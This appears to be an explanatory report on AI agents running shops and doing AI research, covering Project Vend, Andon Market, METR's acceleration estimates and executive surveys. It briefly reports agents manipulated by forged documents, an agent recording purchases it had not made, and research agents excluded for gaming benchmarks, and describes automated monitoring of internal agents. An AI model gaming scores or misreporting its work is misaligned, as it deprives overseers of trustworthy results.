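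Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first test. For about a month in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system. Employees of Andon Labs filled the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, acted as the wholesaler.

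The shop lost money. Claudius found suppliers quickly, even for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, but it was a poor trader. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius promised to keep the request in mind instead of making the sale. After one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs and offered many of the cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the shop's steepest loss.

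Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic's employees, who made up almost all of its customers. On a drink that costs the shop $2.40 and sells for $3.00, the discount turns a 60-cent profit into a 15-cent loss. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced it would end its discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A customer suggested Claudius's best business idea, a service for ordering unusual items in advance.

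### Tools, procedures and a second agent

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the months up to December, during which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing prices, and stock records that always showed what each item had cost. It still had to check with a person before buying anything. Weeks with a loss became rare.

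Anthropic had also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, to set targets and limit how much Claudius gave away. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also miscalculated how much Claudius still had to sell to reach a $15,000 target after sales of $2,649.20, giving the figure as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. Both agents ran on the same model and shared its weaknesses, so Seymour gave little protection against Claudius's mistakes. Feng and colleagues worry about people who approve whatever an agent proposes, and an agent supervising another agent can evidently make the same mistake.

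Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite Seymour. It gives more credit to a procedure that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price and to a separate agent that took over custom clothing. The experiment can't separate these causes, because the models, tools and instructions all changed during the same months, and customers were growing tired of asking for discounts. Still, the procedure is a plausible cause, because checking costs first prevents the mistake that had lost the most money.

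Claudius also opened shops in New York and London, but Anthropic decided to open them because its staff there felt left out. When an employee proposed a new kind of deal, a contract to fix the price of onions months in advance, both agents were ready to sign. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

The agents also had trouble working out who had authority over them. One employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a colleague had been elected chief executive. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, whom Anthropic let run their own test, talked Claudius into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Seymour then made everything free because of a forged board document. A fraud like this costs a vending business very little, but an agent that could buy companies would be a much more attractive target.

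A later agent, Andon Labs' Vendo, was harder to fool. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 *Fortune* journalists gave the agent orders before a conference in June 2026. Vendo rejected a request that came with a fake letter on hotel stationery, but it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before the event.

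### A shop with a three-year lease

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in an expensive part of San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop sells books, candles, prints, games and its own merchandise.

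Luna made some beginner's mistakes. It ordered too many candles, according to the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It also scheduled too few staff for the busy part of the weekend and changed the schedule after talking to the team, according to bzh.life, a Ukrainian site that summarised Bloomberg's report.

Luna predicted a profit within three months, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported shortly after the opening. The founders correctly thought this unlikely. By mid-September, after five months, the shop had made about $20,000 in sales and had just over $60,000 of its budget left, according to the German trade publication etailment. Luna was charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. An employee said many of the goods came from Amazon, which may explain such prices,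 since a shop that buys at retail has to charge more than other retailers to make a profit.

### Where the money went

The reported figures are inconsistent unless someone else paid some of the bills. If all the sales income went into Luna's budget, Luna had $120,000 to spend and spent about $60,000 of it. Five months' rent at $7,500 comes to $37,500, and using Claude cost about $20,000, which would leave only $2,500 of the $60,000 for stock, decoration and wages.

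According to etailment, Andon Labs has to pay the Claude bill. It also employs the staff and guarantees their pay. At $20 an hour, roughly San Francisco's minimum wage, two full-time workers would cost about $35,000 over five months. Rent and wages together would then exceed the $60,000 that Luna spent, so Andon Labs probably paid for at least one of them outside the budget, though the figures are consistent with either.

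The $40,000 fall in the budget therefore understates the shop's loss. In an interview with Sherwood News, *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said it was aiming for an average profit margin in the mid-30s. If the shop achieved 35%, it paid $13,000 for the goods it sold for $20,000. The table uses that margin and the wage assumption above.

| Five months of trading | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
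| Sales | $20,000 |
| Cost of the goods sold | −$13,000 |
| Rent | −$37,500 |
| Wages | −$35,000 |
| Use of Claude | −$20,000 |
| Result | −$85,500 |

The true loss could be smaller if the staff worked fewer hours, or larger because the table leaves out the cost of decoration and unsold goods. Either way, the shop would have made a heavy loss even if Claude had been free. At $4,000 a month, Luna probably costs less than a full-time shop manager in San Francisco would.

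The shop's main problem is low sales. According to bzh.life, Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent and wages come to about $485 a day on the assumptions above, so Luna's figure is reasonable as a target for profit on goods but far too low as a target for sales. At a 35% margin, the shop would need sales of nearly $1,400 a day to cover rent and wages, but it was averaging about $133.

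Better reordering and scheduling could hardly increase sales tenfold. The shop probably needs different goods, a different kind of customer or a cheaper location, and choosing these is closer to strategic decision-making.

### Which decisions Luna made

Luna is responsible for dozens of decisions a day, including orders, prices and schedules, and makes most of them without human input, according to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written by Luna. Luna takes "strategic uncertainties" to a board of people at Andon Labs. It told Sherwood News that large purchases, shifts in policy and changes to opening hours need the board's approval.

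An agent's description of its own powers is weak evidence. In the same interview, Luna called itself the shop's owner and said a trade union would bargain with it, although Andon Labs owns the shop and employs the workers. But the division of work it described fits what happened.

| Decision | Type | Who made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reordering bottled water | Operational | Luna, until a person objected |
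| Prices and weekly shifts | Operational | Luna |
| Opening hours | Operational, since they are easy to change back | Luna at first, with board approval for changes |
| Rules on attendance | Between the two | Luna |
| Brand and kinds of goods | Partly strategic | Luna |
| Large purchases | Strategic if hard to reverse | Luna proposes, the board approves |
| City, premises, lease, budget and goal | Strategic | Andon Labs |

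The lease is the largest commitment and the hardest to reverse. It costs $270,000 over three years, almost three times the money Luna received. Andon Labs signed it before Luna had chosen any products, so Luna never had to decide whether a shop on that street was a good idea. In the terms used for the retail chain, people had framed the problem and picked the option, and Luna had to carry it out.

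The choice of brand and goods is the best test of Luna's strategic judgment, because Luna made it alone and had no earlier results to learn from. Judging by sales, the choice went badly. But a shop can replace its goods within weeks, so this decision was much easier to reverse than the lease, and in five months Luna could have tried several ranges.

The board also corrected Luna's small decisions. Luna kept reordering bottled water until Leah Stamm, who oversees the shop's finances, asked whether the shop needed it. Luna then cancelled the order and offered free tap water. By Luna's account, though, Stamm had also told it to stop deferring so many decisions about prices and stock.

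### A dismissal after a reminder

One of Luna's workers was late for 17 of 23 shifts. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that this lateness sometimes kept the shop closed for hours. Luna had written attendance rules in the spring, but they were no longer in its memory. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for months relies on stored notes, which have no effect unless the agent looks them up.

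In August, Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules and then assess whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation before carrying it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna was then too hasty in replacing the worker, recommending a candidate who had missed the first interview and may not have had the right qualifications.

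Accounts differ on how lenient Luna had been. Stan reports months of warnings and extra training, while etailment mentions 27 late arrivals without a warning. That figure may include other workers, or the two reports may define a warning differently. Citing *Der Spiegel*, etailment adds that Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law.

Luna only made a recommendation about the dismissal, although headlines treated it as a machine taking power over a worker. Like a good adviser, Luna reached a sensible answer once somebody had asked the right question and pointed it to the right document. An executive has to notice problems unprompted, and Luna had failed to notice this one for months, even though each late opening was a sign of it. A strategic plan that is slowly failing gives fewer and less obvious signs than a shop that repeatedly opens late.

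### A café and a gift-card shop

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee, while Mona handles hiring, supplies and most other management. In its first weeks the café took in more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 of its budget remained, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. TBS Graduates' *AI manages Swedish café while humans still brew the coffee* reports that the original budget was over $21,000 and that much of it went on setup. An early loss like this is normal for a café and doesn't show whether Mona manages it well.

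Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no stove, according to Andon Labs, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). When the staff objected, it suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because the fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. This solved the spoilage problem, but Mona ignored that canned tomatoes don't suit fresh sandwiches. The baristas eventually put such purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

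Other companies have begun to make similar claims. The press release *An AI built a startup, hired its own team* (plusmore, 2026) describes an online gift-card shop that began when the company asked Claude Opus 5.5 to design a start-up. The model made itself chief executive and created other agents for finance, technology and compliance. A human board approves anything that moves money, launches a feature or addresses the public, so people can veto almost every consequential decision. The announcement gives no sales or profit figures, so for now it is evidence only that an agent can plan how a company is organised.

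### Success, publicity and the limits of one shop

Petersson told Lichtenberg that after six months the vending business was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". He also said he doubted people could run it much better by the time it was a year old. He thinks AI could run a vending company now, a company like Walmart in about two years and health care in about five. He expects the delay to come from regulation and the unpredictability of the physical world rather than a lack of intelligence.

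Petersson offered no accounts to support the claim about vending. After about six months, Anthropic reported that its agents still needed a great deal of human help, including to get them out of awkward situations with customers. Andon Market also fits his explanation poorly. Luna's difficulties with employment law do concern regulation, but neither regulation nor the physical world explains why it forgot its own rules or charged $48 for a $25 book. Petersson does concede that agents do best in simple businesses and struggle when many requests arrive at once.

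Critics doubt that Andon Market is a serious business. Barmann calls it a stunt with no clear purpose except to promote Andon Labs, though he thinks it may foreshadow how ordinary companies will operate. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a report by the local news site SFGATE, describes the shop in its headline as having no customers and nothing useful to sell.

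The shop can be both publicity and research, but the publicity makes its results harder to interpret. Some people may visit or buy only because an AI runs it, which would raise sales above those of an ordinary shop with the same goods. But Andon Labs gains attention whether Luna succeeds or fails, so the experiment may have let mistakes continue. An owner who depended on the income would probably have changed the stock or replaced the manager within months.

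Andon Market shows that an AI agent can find contractors, hire people and keep a shop supplied for five months, and that it can also lose track of a policy it wrote. One shop can't show how often either would happen elsewhere. Its loss is also weak evidence about whether AI manages worse than people do, because many new shops lose money at first and Andon Labs had no similar shop with a human manager for comparison. Suppose such a shop has a 70% chance of losing money in its first five months if AI manages as well as a typical human manager, and a 90% chance if it manages worse. Someone who considered the two equally likely should, after seeing one loss, raise the probability that AI manages worse from 50% to only 56% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7)).

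Luna's model is also no longer among the best. In CoffeeBench, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned about five times as much as a set of fixed rules. Sonnet 5.5 might well keep better track of its policies and buy its books more cheaply. But those improvements would bring Andon Market closer to breaking even only if the model found goods that many more people in the neighbourhood wanted to buy, or concluded that no such goods existed and advised Andon Labs to give up the lease.

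## How much of the direction of AI research is set by AI

Andon Labs signed the lease on its shop before Luna made any decisions, and in most of the other cases so far, people had also chosen what the system would work on. AI companies are a likely place to find any exceptions, because their staff can use new models first and do most of their work on computers. Agents already do much of this work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its software in May 2026.

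Choosing what to research is also a strategic decision when the project is large, because it commits scarce computing power to something that may not work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes what happened after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August 2026. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17% from a larger base, which offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, so running one project usually means putting off another.

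A research project has five stages. Suppose a company's model flatters its users. The first stage is choosing a question, which might mean looking for the cause of the flattery instead of improving the model's mathematics. The second is designing an experiment, such as training two copies of the model on different data, and the third is running it. The fourth is interpreting the result, since a difference between the copies could be due to chance. The fifth is deciding whether to run a larger test, try another idea or give up.

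Choosing the research question and deciding what to do next do most to set the direction of research, but these decisions vary greatly in scale. Picking the next half-hour experiment is an operational decision, since the result arrives quickly and a bad choice does little harm, while giving a quarter of the computing power to one class of models is a strategic decision.

### What it means for Claude to lead

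In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale of six automation levels, AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the four levels in the table.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
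| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Direct the work closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5 | Finds the problem, decides what work it needs, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing |

Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so Claude did most of the rest under close direction. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

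At AL4, Claude still starts from a prompt that normally comes from a person, so "leads" does not mean that it sets the direction. Anthropic could raise its figure from 26% to 100% without letting Claude choose any of the questions. The scale is also a poor way to detect whether Claude has started choosing them, because AL5 requires AI to do everything. If Claude chose all of the questions and people ran the experiments, the work would not reach AL5.

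Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. A constant bias in those ratings could not by itself produce a rise from under 1% to 26%. But written records may not show who first had an idea, especially if it came up in conversation.

People also check very few of the agents' individual actions. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. With so many agents, people have to keep control mainly by setting the goals and judging the finished work.

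### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that "people still set our research priorities" and decide which results to pursue and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

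The intern often needs help even with tasks that people have defined. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be a small correction or a new plan, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the thinking people did.

OpenAI also classified its agents' text by the kind of research work it served. Every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. That share can understate the agents' influence on research direction, because planning takes few words. If an agent wrote 500 words of advice about which project to pursue and then 100,000 words of code, planning would make up about 0.5% of its output even if the researchers followed all of the advice.

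According to gentic.news, Anthropic made a more direct comparison between models' choices of the next step in research sessions and the choices people had made. Claude Opus 4.5 made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This is good evidence that models are improving at small decisions about what to do next, but weak evidence about larger choices, because the purpose of a session is usually settled before those decisions arise. Anthropic still considered people better at choosing which problems matter and at recognising a dead end.

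### Two questions without a score

In most tests of AI research, agents try to improve a number. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Each paper's authors then graded the agent's work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

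Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. But the graders scored the papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

The agents' initial ideas were reasonable, and both graders noticed that the ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents then tested their ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or invented, and they dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents ended with more than half of their model budget unspent.

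A negative result from a small test is a poor reason to abandon an idea. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and the test would detect a real effect 40% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time. After a negative result, the chance that the idea is right falls only to 21% (0.3 × 0.6 ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.95)). An agent that treats such results as refutations will discard many good ideas. If a company let such agents do its early testing, they would affect the direction of its research even if people chose every question, because those people would mostly see the ideas that survived.

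A separate reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and its reviews included many of the faults that the human graders later found. The writing agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but kept the same approach. One reason may be that the reviews listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the writing agents treated them all as equally important.

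Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. However, a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex failed in nearly all the same ways, so the original model and harness were probably not the main cause of the failures. Newer models may do better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities AI research requires are also getting harder to measure.

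Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators to predict the outcome. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. This was too pessimistic, but the collaborators predicted the agents' other weaknesses more accurately. Ten of the twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and most of those who expected a rejection blamed a lack of creativity and judgment.

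### Ten problems with a score

Agents did much better when people gave them both a problem and a way to measure success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built agents that try to correct unwanted behaviour in language models. The team chose ten kinds of behaviour, including flattery, deception and revealing private information, and for each one ran five Claude Opus 4.8 agents in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and used the scores on three to five benchmarks to choose its next attempt.

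For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The team then gave 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents' best method was also picked from roughly 150, while the humans had 30 ideas, about four for each problem. If every method were equally good and the scores differed only by luck, the best of 150 would typically score 2.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with one for the best of four.

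Another of the team's experiments tested whether agents benefit from a human setting their initial direction. In 30 new runs the agents started from a human idea, and in 30 others they chose their own starting point. The human ideas did not improve the results, and the team suggests that such agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. But "direction" here means only the training method an agent tries first. People had already chosen the problems, the benchmarks and the limits on training. The choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal, because when agents worked to improve only one, their methods did not carry over to others.

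The table shows who did what in the two studies.

| Stage | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen, Wen and Kirchner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the question | People | People |
| Designing the experiment | Agents, often with poor data | Agents |
| Running it | Agents | Agents |
| Interpreting the result | Agents, who concluded too much from small tests | Mostly benchmarks that people had chosen |
| Deciding what comes next | Agents, who gave up on ideas too early | Agents, using the scores |

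The agents in the second study could make many bad guesses, because 150 half-hour attempts take only 75 hours of training on one processor. No company could train its largest model 150 times to find the best plan. Researchers instead have to judge from small experiments what will work on a large scale, and misjudging small experiments was the main weakness of the agents that had no score to guide them.

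Agents can also exploit a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others had built training data to imitate the benchmark.

It is unclear which study is closer to the work that drives progress at AI companies. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of that work is open-ended and how much consists of improving known scores. If most of it consists of improving known scores, agents could speed up research a great deal while people still chose the questions.

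### Whether research has become faster

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it called a speedup above two times plausible. The estimate matters because Anthropic has set itself a threshold of two years of progress in one year. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by that point the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely.

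METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

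Part of the evidence is a capability index that combines the results of many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made other choices in the analysis, and that the estimate was 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

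METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's work. If Anthropic's rate of work rose to 1.9 times its old level and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate would have risen to about 1.2 times that level without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment.

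There are two main reasons to doubt a lasting doubling. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. The case for one also depends on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz believes that progress has sped up, but concedes that the released models alone could also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate.

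Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) had objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

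In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small randomised pilot, participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from using the newer model instead of the older one, not the gain over working without AI. METR, rather than the models, chose the task.

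Even if the employees were right about their own work, the company could still be only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of research work 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged. The research then takes 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12, or about half, of the time it took before. If the faster part took no time, research would still be only 2.2 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR similarly argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck, there is a limit to how much more code a company will produce, however fast the coding becomes. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

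The slow part of research might be choosing questions and weighing results, or it might be waiting for experiments to finish, since OpenAI names computing power as another limit on progress. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and seldom through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this may soon change. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that, according to METR, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

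## How far executives and the law let AI systems decide

Executives at large companies already consult AI about strategic decisions, but hardly any expect it to make those decisions alone within three years. Company law in many countries also bars AI from serving as a director. A board that keeps the right to decide can still approve whatever its software recommends, so the effect of AI advice on what people do also matters.

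### What leaders use AI for

Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) reports an August and September 2025 survey of 500 top executives, including 100 chief executives, at organisations with annual revenue or budgets above $10 billion. For strategic decisions such as entering a market or buying a company, 17% of the executives used AI actively, meaning at several stages and as standard practice, and another 42% used it only in isolated cases. They expected active use to reach 38% within one to three years.

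The question was whether executives used AI tools "to support or inform" strategic decisions, so the figures cover the use of AI for advice. The meaning of AI was also broad enough that a finance chief whose dashboard predicts quarterly earnings would count as a user, even if they had never used a language model.

About 1% of the executives, or five people, expected AI's primary role in one to three years to be making autonomous strategic decisions. That figure leaves out anyone who expected AI mostly to analyse markets and occasionally to make a strategic decision alone. Executives told IBM that AI makes an estimated 25% of operational decisions. This is a share of decisions, not of executives, so it isn't comparable with the 1%, but leaders seem to find autonomy much easier to accept in operations than in strategy.

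When AI contradicts their judgment, 1% of the executives Capgemini surveyed tend to follow it and 16% tend to override it. The others question it further, rerun the analysis or talk to their team. Only 7% actively used AI in all their group meetings, so executives mostly consult it individually.

Lagonsin (2026), in *Leaders use AI mainly for routine tasks, survey finds*, describes a survey with more modest results. Of the leaders surveyed, 69% used AI to search for information, 68% to summarise documents and 58% to draft emails, but only 28% used it for financial modelling and 27% for scenario planning. According to General Assembly's *Business Leaders Still Primarily Use AI for Simple Tasks* (2026), the respondents, surveyed on 8 April 2026, were 524 directors, vice presidents and chief officers at American and British companies with at least 100 employees. Many were therefore less senior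 than the executives Capgemini surveyed and worked for much smaller companies.

Routine uses can still affect strategy. If the retail chain's directors read a model's two-page summary of a 200-page report on Portugal, the summary determines which risks they see.

Both sponsors have a commercial interest in AI. Capgemini advises companies on it, and General Assembly sells AI training, so it benefits from the finding that leaders with special training use AI in more advanced ways. Those leaders may have been keener on AI before they were trained. Executives may also understate their use of AI. Capgemini Research Institute cites a study by the software company SAP in which 54% of top executives admitted hiding it.

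BCG, another consultancy, surveyed strategy leaders and found that AI had brought consistent benefits only in market intelligence and research. It had not materially improved work on mergers, partnerships or choosing which businesses to own, though the leaders expected gains in all their activities within two years.

### What AI advice does to the person who receives it

In Capgemini's survey, 47% of executives said AI had at least noticeably improved the quality of their decisions. These judgments may be wrong, because in experiments advice can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

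*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) summarises an experiment published in *Harvard Business Review*. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent price chart for the chip maker Nvidia and privately forecast its share price a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a new forecast.

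The people who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average and became less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20 and became more accurate. The ChatGPT users were also more likely than before to give prices with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

The result on accuracy is weaker than the sample size suggests, because everyone forecast the same price and there was only one outcome. If Nvidia's shares had soared that month, the optimists would probably have done better. The change in optimism is firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on the outcome. But nobody reconsidered their forecast without either ChatGPT or colleagues, so the experiment can't separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of having no colleagues to talk to. ChatGPT also had no live market data, unlike the forecasting systems that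 now rival superforecasters.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) measured how AI advice affected real businesses. The researchers randomly assigned 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs to receive either an AI mentor or a standard business guide. The mentor, built on GPT-4, answered questions over WhatsApp with three to five suggestions each time. The median participant was 26 years old and had been running a business for one year. The researchers asked about revenue and profit in four surveys over the following two months and combined the answers into one index. The table shows the mentor's effect in standard deviations of that index.

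| Entrepreneurs | Effect of the mentor | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No clear change |
| Below the median before the experiment | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly 10% lower |
| Above the median before the experiment | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | About 15% higher |

The benefit to stronger entrepreneurs could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero, but the difference between the stronger and weaker halves is harder to attribute to chance. Otis and colleagues first thought the weaker entrepreneurs had done worse because they asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, concludes that the gap appears to come from which suggestions each entrepreneur chose to carry out, rather than from the questions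 they asked or the advice they received.

This could happen if, for example, the mentor made five suggestions, two that would raise profit by 10% and three that would lower it by 5%. Entrepreneurs who picked one at random would gain 1% on average, so the same list could help some businesses and harm others while having almost no average effect. Romasanta and colleagues recommend using models to widen the range of options, but a wider range is useful only to a board that can tell which options to reject.

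The design of the tool may also matter. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Camuffo and colleagues, 2026) studied 976 managers, recruited online, who each wrote a plan for a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. They estimated the plan's chance of success, then revised both the plan and the estimate. One group revised alone, and a second could use GPT-4o as an ordinary chatbot. A third used a tool, also built on GPT-4o, that passed each request to one of two specialised assistants. One assistant helped to develop a causal theory of why the plan would work, and the other explained the method. The chatbot and the tool looked the same to users.

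Two experts rated each plan from 1 to 5 without knowing how the manager had produced it. The table compares managers who had AI with those who worked alone. An asterisk marks a difference with a p-value below 0.05.

| Managers | AI they used | Own estimate of success | Expert rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 976 | Chatbot | +1.7 points | +0.26* |
| All 976 | Specialised tool | +3.3 points* | −0.03 |
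| 184 with at least ten years in management | Chatbot | +0.8 points | +0.20 |
| 184 with at least ten years in management | Specialised tool | +4.0 points | +0.42* |
| 113 with a PhD | Chatbot | +4.7 points* | +0.55 |
| 113 with a PhD | Specialised tool | +8.4 points* | +0.16 |

On average, the specialised tool made managers more optimistic without improving their plans. Managers with PhDs became the most optimistic, although the tool did not clearly improve their plans either. They may have been judging plans they had barely worked on. Among managers with PhDs, 64% of those with the specialised tool asked it only one question, compared with 34% of those with the chatbot. In the whole sample, people who asked a single question most often used it to hand over the entire task.

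Experienced managers' confidence in their plans rose by 0.39 on a seven-point scale, more than the 0.23 for all users of the tool, although Camuffo and colleagues conclude that these managers improved their plans without "confidence inflation". The rise may have been justified, since their plans improved. But the improvement needs confirming, because its p-value of 0.046 is weak evidence in a study that compared two tools in several subgroups. Expert ratings also can't show whether any of the start-ups would have succeeded.

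### Formal and real authority

A manager who asks an AI system one question and adopts its answer still has the right to decide but barely exercises it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, actual influence over what is decided. In this theory, real authority depends on who has the information.

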